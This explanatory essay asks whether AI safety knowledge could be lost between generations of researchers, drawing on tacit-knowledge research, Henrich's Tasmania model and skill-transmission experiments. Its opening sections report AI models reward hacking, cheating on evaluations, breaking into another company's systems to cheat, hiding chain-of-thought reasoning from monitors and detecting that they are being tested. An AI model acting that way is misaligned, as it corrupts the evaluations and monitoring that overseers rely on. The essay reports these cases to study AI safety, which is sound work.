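# Could AI safety knowledge be lost between generations of researchers?

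## What AI safety researchers know, and what losing it would mean

AI safety research is technical work on making AI systems behave as intended and on detecting when they do not. Much of it is called alignment, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) defines as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values. The report, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the field into four areas. Researchers assess risks, largely by testing what a model can do and what it tends to do. They develop methods for building systems that meet a specification. They work on control, which means monitoring running systems and intervening when one misbehaves. They also study how society can cope with the failures that still occur. Safety researchers work in frontier labs (the companies that train the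 most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), government institutes, universities and non-profit groups.

Other technical fields have lost skills they once had, sometimes while the written records survived. Whether the same could happen to AI safety depends first on what its researchers know and can do.

### Five kinds of knowledge

Many of the clearest examples come from work on reward hacking. Developers train modern models by reinforcing outputs that score well on some measure, such as passing software tests. A model "reward hacks" when it finds a way to score well without doing what the developers wanted. Rogero (2026) surveys the evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

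Some of what the field knows is published, so anyone can read and cite it. For example, in November 2025 Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to reward hack also became far more likely to deceive, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Training and testing procedures are closer to recipes. Rogero describes one called inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is fine. If the model then hacks, it is still following instructions, so the training does not reward it for defying them, and the developers still learn where their measures can be exploited. The method has known gaps, and nobody understands well why it works. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a public document describing the model and its tests,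 covers investigations of reward hacking, the capacity for sabotage, and evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Such recipes have many fiddly steps, and Casper and Mindermann warn that the outcome of an evaluation can depend substantially on how the testers configure the system.

Researchers need judgement to decide whether to believe the number a procedure produces. In June 2026 the independent evaluator METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on over 100 coding tasks. METR usually measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. This model cheated so often that, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.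 Discarding the cheating attempts meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The estimate could therefore change by a factor of more than twenty depending on decisions that no formula settles. Experts also disagree with one another. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, its main objection was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed.

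Safety knowledge also includes records of what failed. Earlier in 2026, several versions of ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. As Rogero retells it, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward model (a model that scores outputs during training) built to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. It happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. Models learned to mention them, and their outputs went into the training of new models, which reinforced the habit. The habit was harmless, but a quirk in one reward can evidently spread through recycled training data. Other teams know about this case because OpenAI wrote it up.

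The reasons behind existing safeguards are easy to overlook. Many models write out their reasoning in a chain of thought, and developers often use a second AI to monitor it for signs of cheating. Rogero reports that if a model is penalised in training whenever the monitor finds something, it can learn to disguise its reasoning while continuing to cheat. Because the penalty seems an obvious next step, an engineer who inherited the rule "keep the monitor out of the training signal" without the explanation could take the rule for an oversight and remove it.

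### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Most of an experienced evaluator's judgement cannot be emailed to a colleague the way a published result can. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi distinguished explicit from tacit knowledge in their work on nuclear weapons, and *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", so people can store, copy and pass it on by impersonal means such as documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People pass it on mainly by working together, or acquire it afresh through practice.

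*Hivemind* (2026), a paper about sharing knowledge inside organisations, starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell" and lists what tends to stay unwritten at work: the rationale behind design decisions, awareness of past failures, and informal rules of thumb. That list overlaps heavily with the reasons, failure records and judgement of AI safety researchers. According to the paper, this knowledge goes unshared because people are busy, do not know who would benefit from it, and have no institutional routine that prompts them to share it.

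How much of this knowledge researchers could write down may depend on what kind it is. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins separates three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is unspoken simply because someone is keeping it secret or because the expert didn't realise the learner needed to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from sharing in the life of a group. Collins gives the example of a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. He thinks people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that nobody can foresee a way to spell out collective knowledge.

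AI safety researchers work at computers, so bodily skill probably matters little to them. Much of what they leave unsaid looks relational, so a patient interviewer could draw it out. Deciding what counts as cheating looks more like the baker's problem, because it depends on what the designer of a task would have accepted, and people learn that partly from colleagues. Collins adds that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the learner, who has to spend time with an expert in each case. Nobody can therefore tell in advance how much of an expert's skill a written guide would capture.

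### Living, dead and lost traditions

Samo Burja, who writes about how institutions work and decay, defines a tradition as a body of knowledge that several generations have worked on in succession. His definition includes everyday cases, such as senior engineers teaching junior ones how a codebase really works. He divides traditions into living, dead and lost ones. A tradition is living if people have passed the knowledge on to successors who understand it, whether or not it is correct. Cryptography is his example. A tradition is dead if only its outward forms survive, as when scholars can recite Aristotle but cannot argue as he did. It is lost if nothing has been passed on, or so little that only its critics' words remain, as with the theology of the medieval Cathars.

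Burja lists signs by which an outsider might recognise a living tradition. Its practitioners pass on ways to verify new work against reality and ways to catch copying errors. Torah scribes, for instance, restart an entire scroll after a single mistake. Practitioners also pass on what he calls generating principles, the methods of thought that produced the knowledge, which allow successors to extend it or reconstruct a missing piece. A surviving building or institution is weak evidence of a living tradition. He recommends tracing chains of masters and apprentices and checking whether their work shares methods and concepts.

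The difference is hard to tell because students can appear to have mastered a body of knowledge when they are only reproducing its outward forms, which Burja calls counterfeit understanding. Standardised tests encourage it, and even a master may fail to spot it in a pupil. In AI safety, a team might inherit a suite of evaluations, run it on each new model and report the scores in the proper format. To outsiders it would look much like its predecessors, even though nobody on the team could say when a score was too good to be true.

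Burja supports his argument only with examples. He may well be right that most traditions die or disappear, but he offers no count. Readers of the essay also found its central distinction unclear. One objected that it conflates three questions: whether a tradition has transmitted its original content accurately, whether it is productive today, and whether anyone can now say something true about its origins. Modern mathematics is thriving, but one needs a historian rather than a mathematician to learn how Archimedes thought. This reader thought Catholic ethics does well on origins, fairly well on accuracy and not very well on productivity.

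The objection seems right, and the answers can differ in AI safety too. The field could probably forget its own origins without much harm. For methods, being able to continue the work productively matters most, because the models keep changing and a test that nobody can adapt soon stops being useful. For the reasons behind safeguards and for records of failure, accuracy matters more, because a garbled account of why a rule exists might lead people to keep the wrong part of the rule.

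Another reader thought Burja had overlooked how real-world results correct mistakes. Farmers who have learned their craft badly get poor crops, which corrects them whether or not any institution exists to preserve farming. Martial arts stay effective when students spar, but drift away from what works when students only rehearse forms. AI safety researchers test their methods on real models all the time, which ought to help. But a failed crop is hard to miss, whereas a safety test that has stopped working gives the same result as a good test of a safe model, which is that no problem was found. Casper and Mindermann write that evaluation awareness is already eroding trust in the validity of some assessments.

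### Generations a few years apart

Most of Burja's traditions pass from one lifetime to the next. In AI safety, a research generation is a cohort of people who entered the field at about the same time, and cohorts are only a few years apart. Knowledge passes between people when they change jobs, long before anyone retires. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, describes three careers that included such moves. Korbak wrote his doctorate in the era of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and then worked at Anthropic and OpenAI. Wang interned at OpenAI in 2019, led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute and returned to OpenAI in 2025. Balesni was a founding member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research in 2023 and later joined OpenAI. OpenAI dismissed all three in October 2026.

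Researchers who enter the field at different times also learn from different examples. In 2020, researchers at DeepMind were collecting cases like the video-game boat that circled to collect bonuses and never finished the race. By July 2026, Rogero recounts, OpenAI's models were breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests. Someone who joined the field that summer may never have worked with a model simple enough for its cheating to be obvious.

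### What only looks like loss

Knowledge can be out of reach without being lost. In an essay on knowledge that outsiders can infer but not see, Burja distinguishes between lost, proprietary and tacit knowledge. The distinction between lost and proprietary knowledge is important here because so much AI safety work happens inside companies. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) complains that the most capable systems "sit behind confidentiality walls". OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve even METR's public summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Somebody still has this secret knowledge and can use it, but secrecy raises the risk of loss because fewer people hold the knowledge and outsiders cannot check whether the holders still understand it.

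Some knowledge also becomes obsolete. Researchers regularly introduce benchmarks (standardised tests of a model's abilities), and models soon reach the top of the scale or learn to game them. Little would be lost if everyone forgot how to run a benchmark that no longer distinguishes one model from another. One of Burja's readers pointed out that useful pieces of an old tradition often survive in its successors. A record of how models gamed the benchmark might still be worth keeping, since the next benchmark may have the same weakness.

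Deliberate abandonment means that a group stops doing something it could still do. It is the hardest look-alike of knowledge loss to rule out, because people who have lost a skill have a motive to describe the loss as a choice. Burja calls this a purported change of purpose, and imagines a country that has forgotten how to make swords and announces that combat now favours spears. It helps to check whether the group still had the ability when it decided to stop. If a lab retires an evaluation as outdated when several of its staff could run it again next week and interpret the result, the lab has made a choice, perhaps a good one. If nobody could, the lab's explanation deserves some suspicion.

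### Recovery cost

Real losses vary enormously in severity, which can be measured by the time, money and people needed to regain the capability. Carrigan gives an example from Iran's nuclear programme of know-how that took relatively little to gain. Engineers there had the materials and plenty of information about building centrifuges, but many of their machines became unbalanced and disintegrated. After some effort they found that technicians were assembling parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor spinning at 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions per minute. The remedy was fabric gloves. Carrigan puts the loss at a number of centrifuges and "probably weeks of working time". The Iranians were acquiring this know-how for the first time, but recovering it would take the same sort of resources.

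Readers of Burja's essay gave examples of knowledge that was harder to recover. Enthusiasts have rebuilt fifteenth-century European fighting arts from surviving manuals, with no unbroken line of teachers, but this took a community of people willing to train and experiment. The hardest case was the Rig Veda, a collection of ancient Indian hymns. Reciters preserved its text for about a thousand years before writing reached India, but most of it remained unintelligible until scholars developed the new discipline of modern historical linguistics, and parts are still obscure.

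Recovery can start only once somebody notices that something is missing. The Iranian engineers could tell from their wrecked machines. A published result in AI safety is probably easy to regain, since a competent team can repeat the experiment if it has a suitable model and enough computing power. Judgement would take longer, because people build it over many cases. The reason behind a safeguard could be the hardest to recover. A team that had forgotten why monitors stay out of the training signal might add one to it, see the number of alarms fall, and conclude that the model had improved.

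## How a small group of learners can lose difficult skills

A group can lose a skill even when nobody decides to give it up and every newcomer tries to learn from the best person available. Most learners end up somewhat worse than their teacher, so the group keeps its standard only if a few happen to do better, which is less likely in a small group. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, built a mathematical model of this idea to explain why the people of Tasmania, whom rising seas had separated from Australia, apparently had fewer and simpler tools than their ancestors. Archaeologists still disagree about Tasmania, but the model is useful either way because it makes clear what has to be true for a group to lose skills like this.

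### How copying errors add up

Henrich imagines N people who practise a skill, such as making fishing nets, each with a skill level z. In every generation, all the learners identify the most skilled person and try to copy them. Henrich (2006) later explained to a critic that "skill" covers knowledge as well as dexterity.

Two numbers describe errors in copying. The first, α, is the typical shortfall, or how far the most common result falls below the teacher's skill level. The second, β, measures how much learners' results vary after the same demonstration. Henrich draws each learner's result from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Most learners end up less skilled than the teacher, but a few in the tail surpass the teacher through luck or experiment. Those few raise the average, so the average shortfall is α − 0.577β, a little smaller than the typical one.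 The 0.577 is a mathematical constant that comes from the shape of the curve.

Learners gain something by copying the best person rather than an average one. If the existing skills also follow a Gumbel curve with spread β, the best of N people will stand about β ln N above the average, where ln is the natural logarithm. The learners then lose α − 0.577β in the copying. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill per generation:

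Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves when this is positive and decays when it is negative. Setting it to zero and solving for N gives the smallest group that can keep the skill:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

In an invented example, β is 1, and α is 8 for a hard skill and 5 for an easier one.

| Skill | Fewest learners needed | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
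|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (α = 8) | about 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| Easier (α = 5) | about 83 | +3.87 | +2.26 |

If the group shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800, the hard skill starts to decay, while the easier one keeps improving but more slowly. About one learner in 3,000 surpasses the teacher at the hard skill. The chance that a generation includes such a learner is about three in four with 4,000 learners, but only about one in four with 800.

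A clever individual may reinvent a better technique, but the next learners copy it imperfectly and lose the improvement again. The decline stops when the skill is simple enough for a group of that size to maintain.

Progress rises slowly with group size because N enters the formula only through its logarithm. Doubling the group adds 0.69β to each generation's progress, whether it grows from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Reducing α raises progress by the full amount of the reduction. If better teaching cut the shortfall in the hard skill from 8 to 7, the minimum would drop from 1,674 learners to about 616, and the group of 800 could keep the skill. Without better teaching, it would have to recruit nearly 900 more people.

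When β is high, group members' attempts at a skill vary widely. This helps the group because the next generation copies only the best of those attempts.

### The Tasmanian evidence

People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, probably on foot. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea covered the land bridge and left a strait about 200 kilometres wide. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, according to Henrich, the entire Aboriginal Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians on the other side of the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, sewn bark canoes and various nets.

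At least part of the gap seems to come from losses in Tasmania. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool in deposits from 7,000 years ago. In deposits 3,000 years younger, the ratio was fifteen to one, and about 3,500 years ago bone tools disappeared from the record. People had probably used some of them to make fitted winter clothing, which Tasmanians did not wear when Europeans met them. Meanwhile, stone tools became smaller and finer. This pattern fits the model, in which harder skills decay while easier ones improve.

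Henrich estimates N from a population of about 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He leaves out children and counts only one sex, because men and women did different work, which gives about 1,000 learners. Leaving out older people, who rarely take up new practices, reduces this to 800. He says his argument does not depend on the exact figure. But he had no measurements of α or β for bone tools or clothing, so he could not check whether 800 was below the threshold. His evidence shows only that the losses have the pattern the model would produce.

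Fishing was the most striking item on his list. On the usual reading of the bones, fish supplied about a fifth of the meat Tasmanians ate between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago. By 3,800 years ago fish bones had vanished from sites all over the island, and early European visitors reported that Tasmanians refused fish with disgust. However, the archaeologist Everett Bassett argued that the older bones might have come from the guts of seals that people had butchered, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replied that seal bones continue through the later layers while fish bones do not. He added that his argument would hold even if Bassett were right, because fishing would then count as a skill Tasmanians had never developed. This second reply seems a little too easy, because a skill that people never had is no evidence of loss, though its absence might still show that the group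 was too small or isolated to develop it.

Other archaeologists thought Tasmanians had made sensible choices. Grease and ochre on the skin may have kept people warmer than clothes in a wet climate, or seals and seabirds may have been a better use of a hunter's time than fish. Because it is hard to tell a loss from a deliberate change, Henrich tested the idea by looking at people in similar places. The Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a colder maritime climate and hunted much the same kinds of animal, but they had bows, barbed spears, nets, bone tools and sewn clothing. They were also at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had kept in contact with the mainland.

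He found a closer parallel in the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands 50 kilometres off northern Australia, who had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, they tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting technology. Since the Tiwi outnumbered the Tasmanians and lived in the tropics, isolation seems to explain the simple technology better than a small population or a cold climate does, although a few islands are too little evidence to be sure.

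### Objections to the model

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, criticized both the model's assumptions and the evidence for it. They objected first to the assumption that everyone finds and copies the single best person, since many studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. In simulations where people learned only from a parent, or copied whatever most others did, a larger population brought no advantage. When people copied at random, a larger population helped only within a certain range of sizes.

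Henrich had anticipated part of this. In his 2004 paper, a fraction p of learning comes from the best person and the rest from parents. This multiplies the right-hand side of the formula by p, so skills change more slowly but the threshold stays the same. But if p is zero, the formula gives no change at all, which means that children copy their parents perfectly. If children fell short of their parents as much as other learners fall short of the expert, a group would need far more people to maintain its skills.

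The shape of the skill curve mattered less. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) replaced the Gumbel distribution with an ordinary bell curve and found that the main result held, although the population had to fall further to produce the same loss.

A second objection concerned what counts as complex. In the model, a complex skill is one that is hard to copy, but other researchers count a tool's parts or look at how strongly the parts depend on one another. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population played a much more limited role under a definition that focuses on how the parts interact, based on the work of the economist Herbert Simon. Vaesen and colleagues also pointed out that people can practise more when they lose their best practitioners. A community whose net-makers have become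 worse might accept a smaller catch or trade for fish instead of giving up nets.

Their argument about Tasmania is probably the most damaging. They wrote that bone points were the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that they are easy to make. Making one involves breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which look harder. If the model explained the loss, Tasmanians should have lost the harder skills first.

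In November 2016 Henrich, Boyd and colleagues published a reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*. They had good evidence on the copying rule. They argued that in many small societies children first learn from their parents and later update what they know by watching someone more skilled. Among the Aka of central Africa, most people said they had learned from a parent, but young men also learned from great elephant hunters. In another study in the Congo Basin, people also named their parents as the source of their knowledge, yet the food taboos they observed as adults did not match their parents'. Asking people who taught them may therefore reveal only the first stage of their learning.

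The reply also included Bell's field study of women in Tonga who were learning a difficult weaving technique. Their skills followed the Gumbel curve, and Bell's estimates of α and β suggested that losses were plausible if the instructors were not skilled enough. Weavers in Tonga had lost the technique after European contact, and people were reconstructing it from a tattered museum specimen.

Henrich and colleagues gave a less detailed reply about Tasmania, leaving the specifics for a separate paper and saying that the theory depended little on any single case. They did note that losing one part of a technology can make the other parts useless. An archer who no longer knows how to make a bowstring has no use for the bow or for the skill of making arrows. Similarly, people might have stopped making bone points, which are easy to make, because they had lost a harder craft that used them, such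 as sewing. This is possible, but the reply included no archaeological evidence for it.

### Who counts as part of the population

Henrich and colleagues' more important objection was to how their critics counted people. N in the model is the effective population, the number of people who learn from one another. It can be smaller than a census figure if groups within a society have little contact, or larger if people also learn from neighbouring societies. Two villages of 200 people may therefore have very different effective populations.

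In *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* (2014), Hill, Wood and colleagues estimated how many others a forager could observe in a lifetime and used that number as N for a moderately difficult skill, one whose α is five times its β. Derex and Mesoudi's 2020 review, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution within Evolving Population Structures*, gives the figures as about 300 adults of the same sex for a hunter-gatherer and about 20 for a male chimpanzee. The threshold for such a skill is 83, as in the easier example above. On these assumptions, human foragers can improve the skill from one generation to the next, even though their own bands may be quite small, while chimpanzees cannot even maintain it.

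Henrich and colleagues describe Kobayashi and Aoki's version of the model, which has separate parameters for the size of the population and the number of people each learner can watch. Both had important effects. This matters in practice because an organisation can change the two separately. Hiring may not give each learner more people to learn from, while introducing existing staff to one another can do so without any hiring.

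### Experiments with groups of different sizes

In a laboratory, researchers can control who learns from whom. Derex and Mesoudi describe a 2013 experiment in which groups of two, four, eight or sixteen people watched demonstrations of how to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, then made their own over a series of trials. Larger groups were less likely to make worse tools over time, and more likely to improve them and to keep making both kinds.

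Andersson and Read (2014) challenged this result in *Group size and cultural complexity*. They reanalysed the same data and concluded that larger groups had performed worse. Derex, Beugin and colleagues, who had run the experiment, replied that the right level of analysis depends on the question. Their reply has some merit, because a larger group may be more likely to contain one person who still makes a good net, even if its typical member is no better than a smaller group's. One such person may be enough to keep the skill alive if the others can learn from them, though the typical member matters more for getting a day's work done.

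Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues varied the number of teachers in *Sociality influences cultural complexity* (2014). In their first experiment, beginners learned to use an image-editing program from either one or five members of the previous generation, then taught the next. Over ten generations, people with five teachers steadily improved, while those with one did not. The second experiment began with trained experts in tying knots. Over the generations, learners with one teacher lost the skill faster than those with five. By the last generation of both experiments, every learner with five teachers outperformed every learner with one.

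This is probably strong evidence for having several teachers, but the design varied group size along with the number of teachers per learner. In *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, one chain had a single learner in each generation and the other had five learners watching five people. Kempe and Mesoudi found a similar effect of group size in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, in which 80 participants solved jigsaw puzzles.

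The clearest contrary result comes from *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), in which 543 students built paper planes in chains of eight generations. Each student saw the planes of one, two or four people from the generation before. The larger groups had an advantage at the start because their planes varied more and the best of them flew further. But only the students who saw one plane made progress, with flights 1.21 metres longer by the eighth generation. Those who saw two planes gained 0.22 metres and those who saw four lost 0.23 metres, though neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. People who worked alone and built eight planes in a row gained 1.38 metres, although they had more practice.

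Students who saw more planes also copied them less faithfully. Fay and colleagues suspected that the extra planes overloaded their memory. Derex and Mesoudi objected that the students had to look at every plane, good or bad, for a fixed time, whereas in Henrich's model people choose whom to copy. According to Fay and colleagues, when learners could choose in the image-editing and knot-tying experiments, they mostly attended to the best performer. The two results may therefore be compatible, because more teachers help when a learner can pick out the best one and has time to learn from them, but can distract a learner who lacks both that ability and the time.

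Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, studied the effects of connection between group members as well as group size. Participants had 45 minutes to discover how to build virtual totem poles, which required a series of inventions that built on one another. Only 18 per cent of people working alone succeeded, compared with 70 per cent in groups of three and 87 per cent in groups of six. Other groups of six were split into three pairs with limited contact between them. Everyone in these groups built a totem pole, and their average score was about the same as in the fully connected groups. The split groups probably did well because the pairs explored different possibilities before sharing what they had found. People who could see what others had made, but not how, scored less than half as much as those who could see both.

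All these experiments used short, artificial tasks, and most did not reproduce the model exactly. Derex and Mesoudi point out, for example, that participants often combined ideas from several people, which nobody does in Henrich's model. Still, the experiments strongly suggest that group size sometimes matters but is not enough on its own.

### Toolkits in Oceania and in farming societies

Outside the laboratory, researchers have compared the toolkits of societies of different sizes. Kline and Boyd studied ten fishing and farming peoples in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of marine foraging tools, with more parts per tool. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found the same tendency among 40 farming and herding peoples from several continents. Population size accounted for about 27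 per cent of the variation in the number of food-getting tools and 39 per cent in the number of parts. The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for rainfall and temperature, which they used to indicate the risk of food shortages.

Hunter-gatherers do not fit the pattern. An earlier study of 20 hunter-gatherer groups by Collard and others found that environmental conditions predicted their toolkits and population size did not. In 2016 Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Two supported population size as the explanation and six did not. Henrich and colleagues called the count misleading because three of the six used the same or very similar data and another contained no empirical test. They also thought the negative studies had used census figures for peoples in close contact with their neighbours.

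The last point is fair in principle, but it does not explain why Collard and colleagues found the relationship among farmers and herders using the same sort of raw population figures. They suggested that hunter-gatherers might share information more readily, which would make up for small numbers, or that population might matter only above roughly 12,000 people, the size of the largest hunter-gatherer group in the earlier sample.

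Specialisation may explain even the positive results. Larger societies tend to have specialists such as blacksmiths and carpenters, who can master difficult techniques because they do not have to learn everything else. Vaesen and colleagues noted that neither of the two favourable studies had allowed for this. Specialisation shrinks the pool of teachers for each skill, since blacksmiths learn from other blacksmiths, but it can still raise the level of skill because specialists get more practice.

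### Teachers and connections in a research field

For a research field, the evidence supports the narrower claim that a difficult skill is at risk when learners have few good teachers within reach. The total number of people in the field is a poor guide to how many good teachers learners can reach.

If 4,000 researchers all learn from one another, the hard skill from the invented example (α = 8, β = 1) improves by 0.87 per generation. If the same people are split evenly among four companies that share nothing with one another, each company has 1,000 learners and the skill declines by 0.52 per generation in all four, even though nobody has left the field. AI safety researchers at different frontier labs are less isolated than this because they publish papers and change employers, but confidentiality has some of the same effect on what they don't publish.

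Henrich's model also overstates the advantage of large groups, because it assumes that one expert can teach everybody at once without spending extra time. Experienced researchers have limited hours for newcomers, so a field that doubles its staff in two years may have more people but worse teaching. In the formula, doubling N has only a small effect because N is inside a logarithm, while a rise in α counts in full. The paper-plane experiment suggests that extra demonstrations may not make up for this if nobody has time to study them. Experiments on teaching give a better idea of how far good instruction can reduce α.

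Learners also have to know whom to copy. If they choose teachers at random, they start from average skill, the β ln N term drops out of the formula, and the group loses α − 0.577β every generation, however large it is. People can judge a net-maker fairly quickly by the catch. Skill at judging AI safety evaluations is harder to recognize because a broken test can go unnoticed, so newcomers may copy whoever is most prominent or sits nearby. This could be a bigger problem for the field than its small size, although nobody seems to have measured it.

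AI safety researchers have some advantages over the people in the model, who can learn only from one another. Researchers also have papers and code, so the model applies mainly to what those leave out. Many researchers are also specialists. If only a dozen people in the world practise a method, then by the formula they can maintain it only if α is no more than about three times β. That condition is demanding, but a dozen people who work on the method every day and teach each newcomer closely might well meet it.

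In the models that Derex and Mesoudi review, new ideas accumulate fastest at a moderate level of connection, because isolated groups lose what they know and tightly connected groups all end up trying the same things. They suggest that hard-to-learn skills may need denser connections than ideas whose value is easy to check. If that is right, a researcher could pick up a new evaluation method from a paper or an occasional visit, but would need regular contact with experienced evaluators to learn when to distrust its results.

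## Skill that written instructions leave out

Newcomers would need less contact with experts if experts could write down everything they know. To find out how much experts leave out, researchers study who manages to copy a device or repeat an experiment, and what help they had. They also ask experts to state the rules they follow, and note what the rules don't cover. Both methods can mislead, because a copy may fail when someone kept a secret or ran out of money, and experts may have reasons to exaggerate how hard their work is to explain.

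### Learning to build a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure when nobody else had got much beyond half that. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simple version before could build another in a few days. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traced how British laboratories learned to make one. The laser suited the study because Collins could easily check whether a laboratory had learned the skill by seeing if its laser worked.

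In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members and later visited the North American laboratories that had supplied the know-how. By the time he wrote, a considerable literature on the laser existed. Several people had tried to build one from written sources alone, including unpublished reports, but nobody he spoke to had succeeded that way. The laboratories that built one after the Canadians did had all visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had hired someone from one. Of the twelve links he mapped, four involved a person moving for a long period.

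Laboratories deliberately kept some of this knowledge secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Some laboratories showed visitors only part of their equipment.

Visits to open laboratories often failed too, because the hosts did not know which details mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer (how strongly the component resists changes in current). Everyone had thought the inductance unimportant, and a Canadian scientist noticed it only because of his previous experience. In another case, a laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group found the electrodes impossible to make, but a second British group had filed theirs roughly to shape from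 templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both versions worked well. Collins thought the groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

Collins gave a simpler example in a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand the big, heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would know to build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

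One sentence in a paper could have solved this problem, if anyone had realised it was needed. The study is therefore good evidence that builders left important things unwritten, but weaker evidence that they could not have written them down. Collins mentioned a later article that included scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to follow it, but began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements. Collins did not yet know whether the laboratory would succeed. He also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading anything.

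Personal contact also had drawbacks. The most advanced British laboratory became harder to approach because it received so many enquiries. The other laboratories could have helped one another, but they made no new contacts even after Collins told them who else was working on the problem.

### Repeating published experiments

Collins studied a handful of laboratories. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which reported its final results in 2021, gives a better idea of how often published methods are sufficient. The team planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. None of the papers described an experiment in enough detail for the team to design a full protocol without asking the original authors. The authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments, but for 32 per cent they were no help at all or did not reply. The team eventually repeated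 50 experiments from 23 papers.

The result of zero out of 193 partly reflects a strict standard, because the team wanted to match each experiment closely rather than just get something similar to work. Much of the missing information was probably explicit knowledge that journals could have required, such as exactly which materials were used. The next stage gives better evidence of the limits of written instructions. Reviewers checked the new protocols before work began, yet about two thirds of those the team started still needed changes once laboratory work was under way.

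### The judgement of weapons designers

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for tacit knowledge in nuclear weapons design, a field with far more money and much better records. Their article, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), drew on interviews with American weapons designers and on the histories of several countries' programmes. MacKenzie reprinted it in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

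Designers used large computer programs, called codes, to predict how a weapon would behave. Some had as many as a million lines and ran on the fastest computers. The codes rested on well-established physics but left parts of it out, so designers adjusted them to fit the results of test explosions. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the measured energy came within 25 per cent of it. Sometimes nobody knew why a code gave the right answer.

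Designers therefore had to judge which parts of a code to trust. One designer tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed, because it was "too dynamic". Newcomers learned by working with senior designers, who also reviewed their proposals. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee estimated that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another estimated about seventy.

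These designers had a motive to say that nobody could write their skill down. Many opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and it helped their case to argue that judgement depends on tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi recognised this and reasonably pointed out that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge, and that the laboratories' computer specialists did not claim the codes were enough. But one failed textbook is weak evidence that the knowledge cannot be written down, since a skilled interviewer might have learned more from the designers than one of them managed to write alone.

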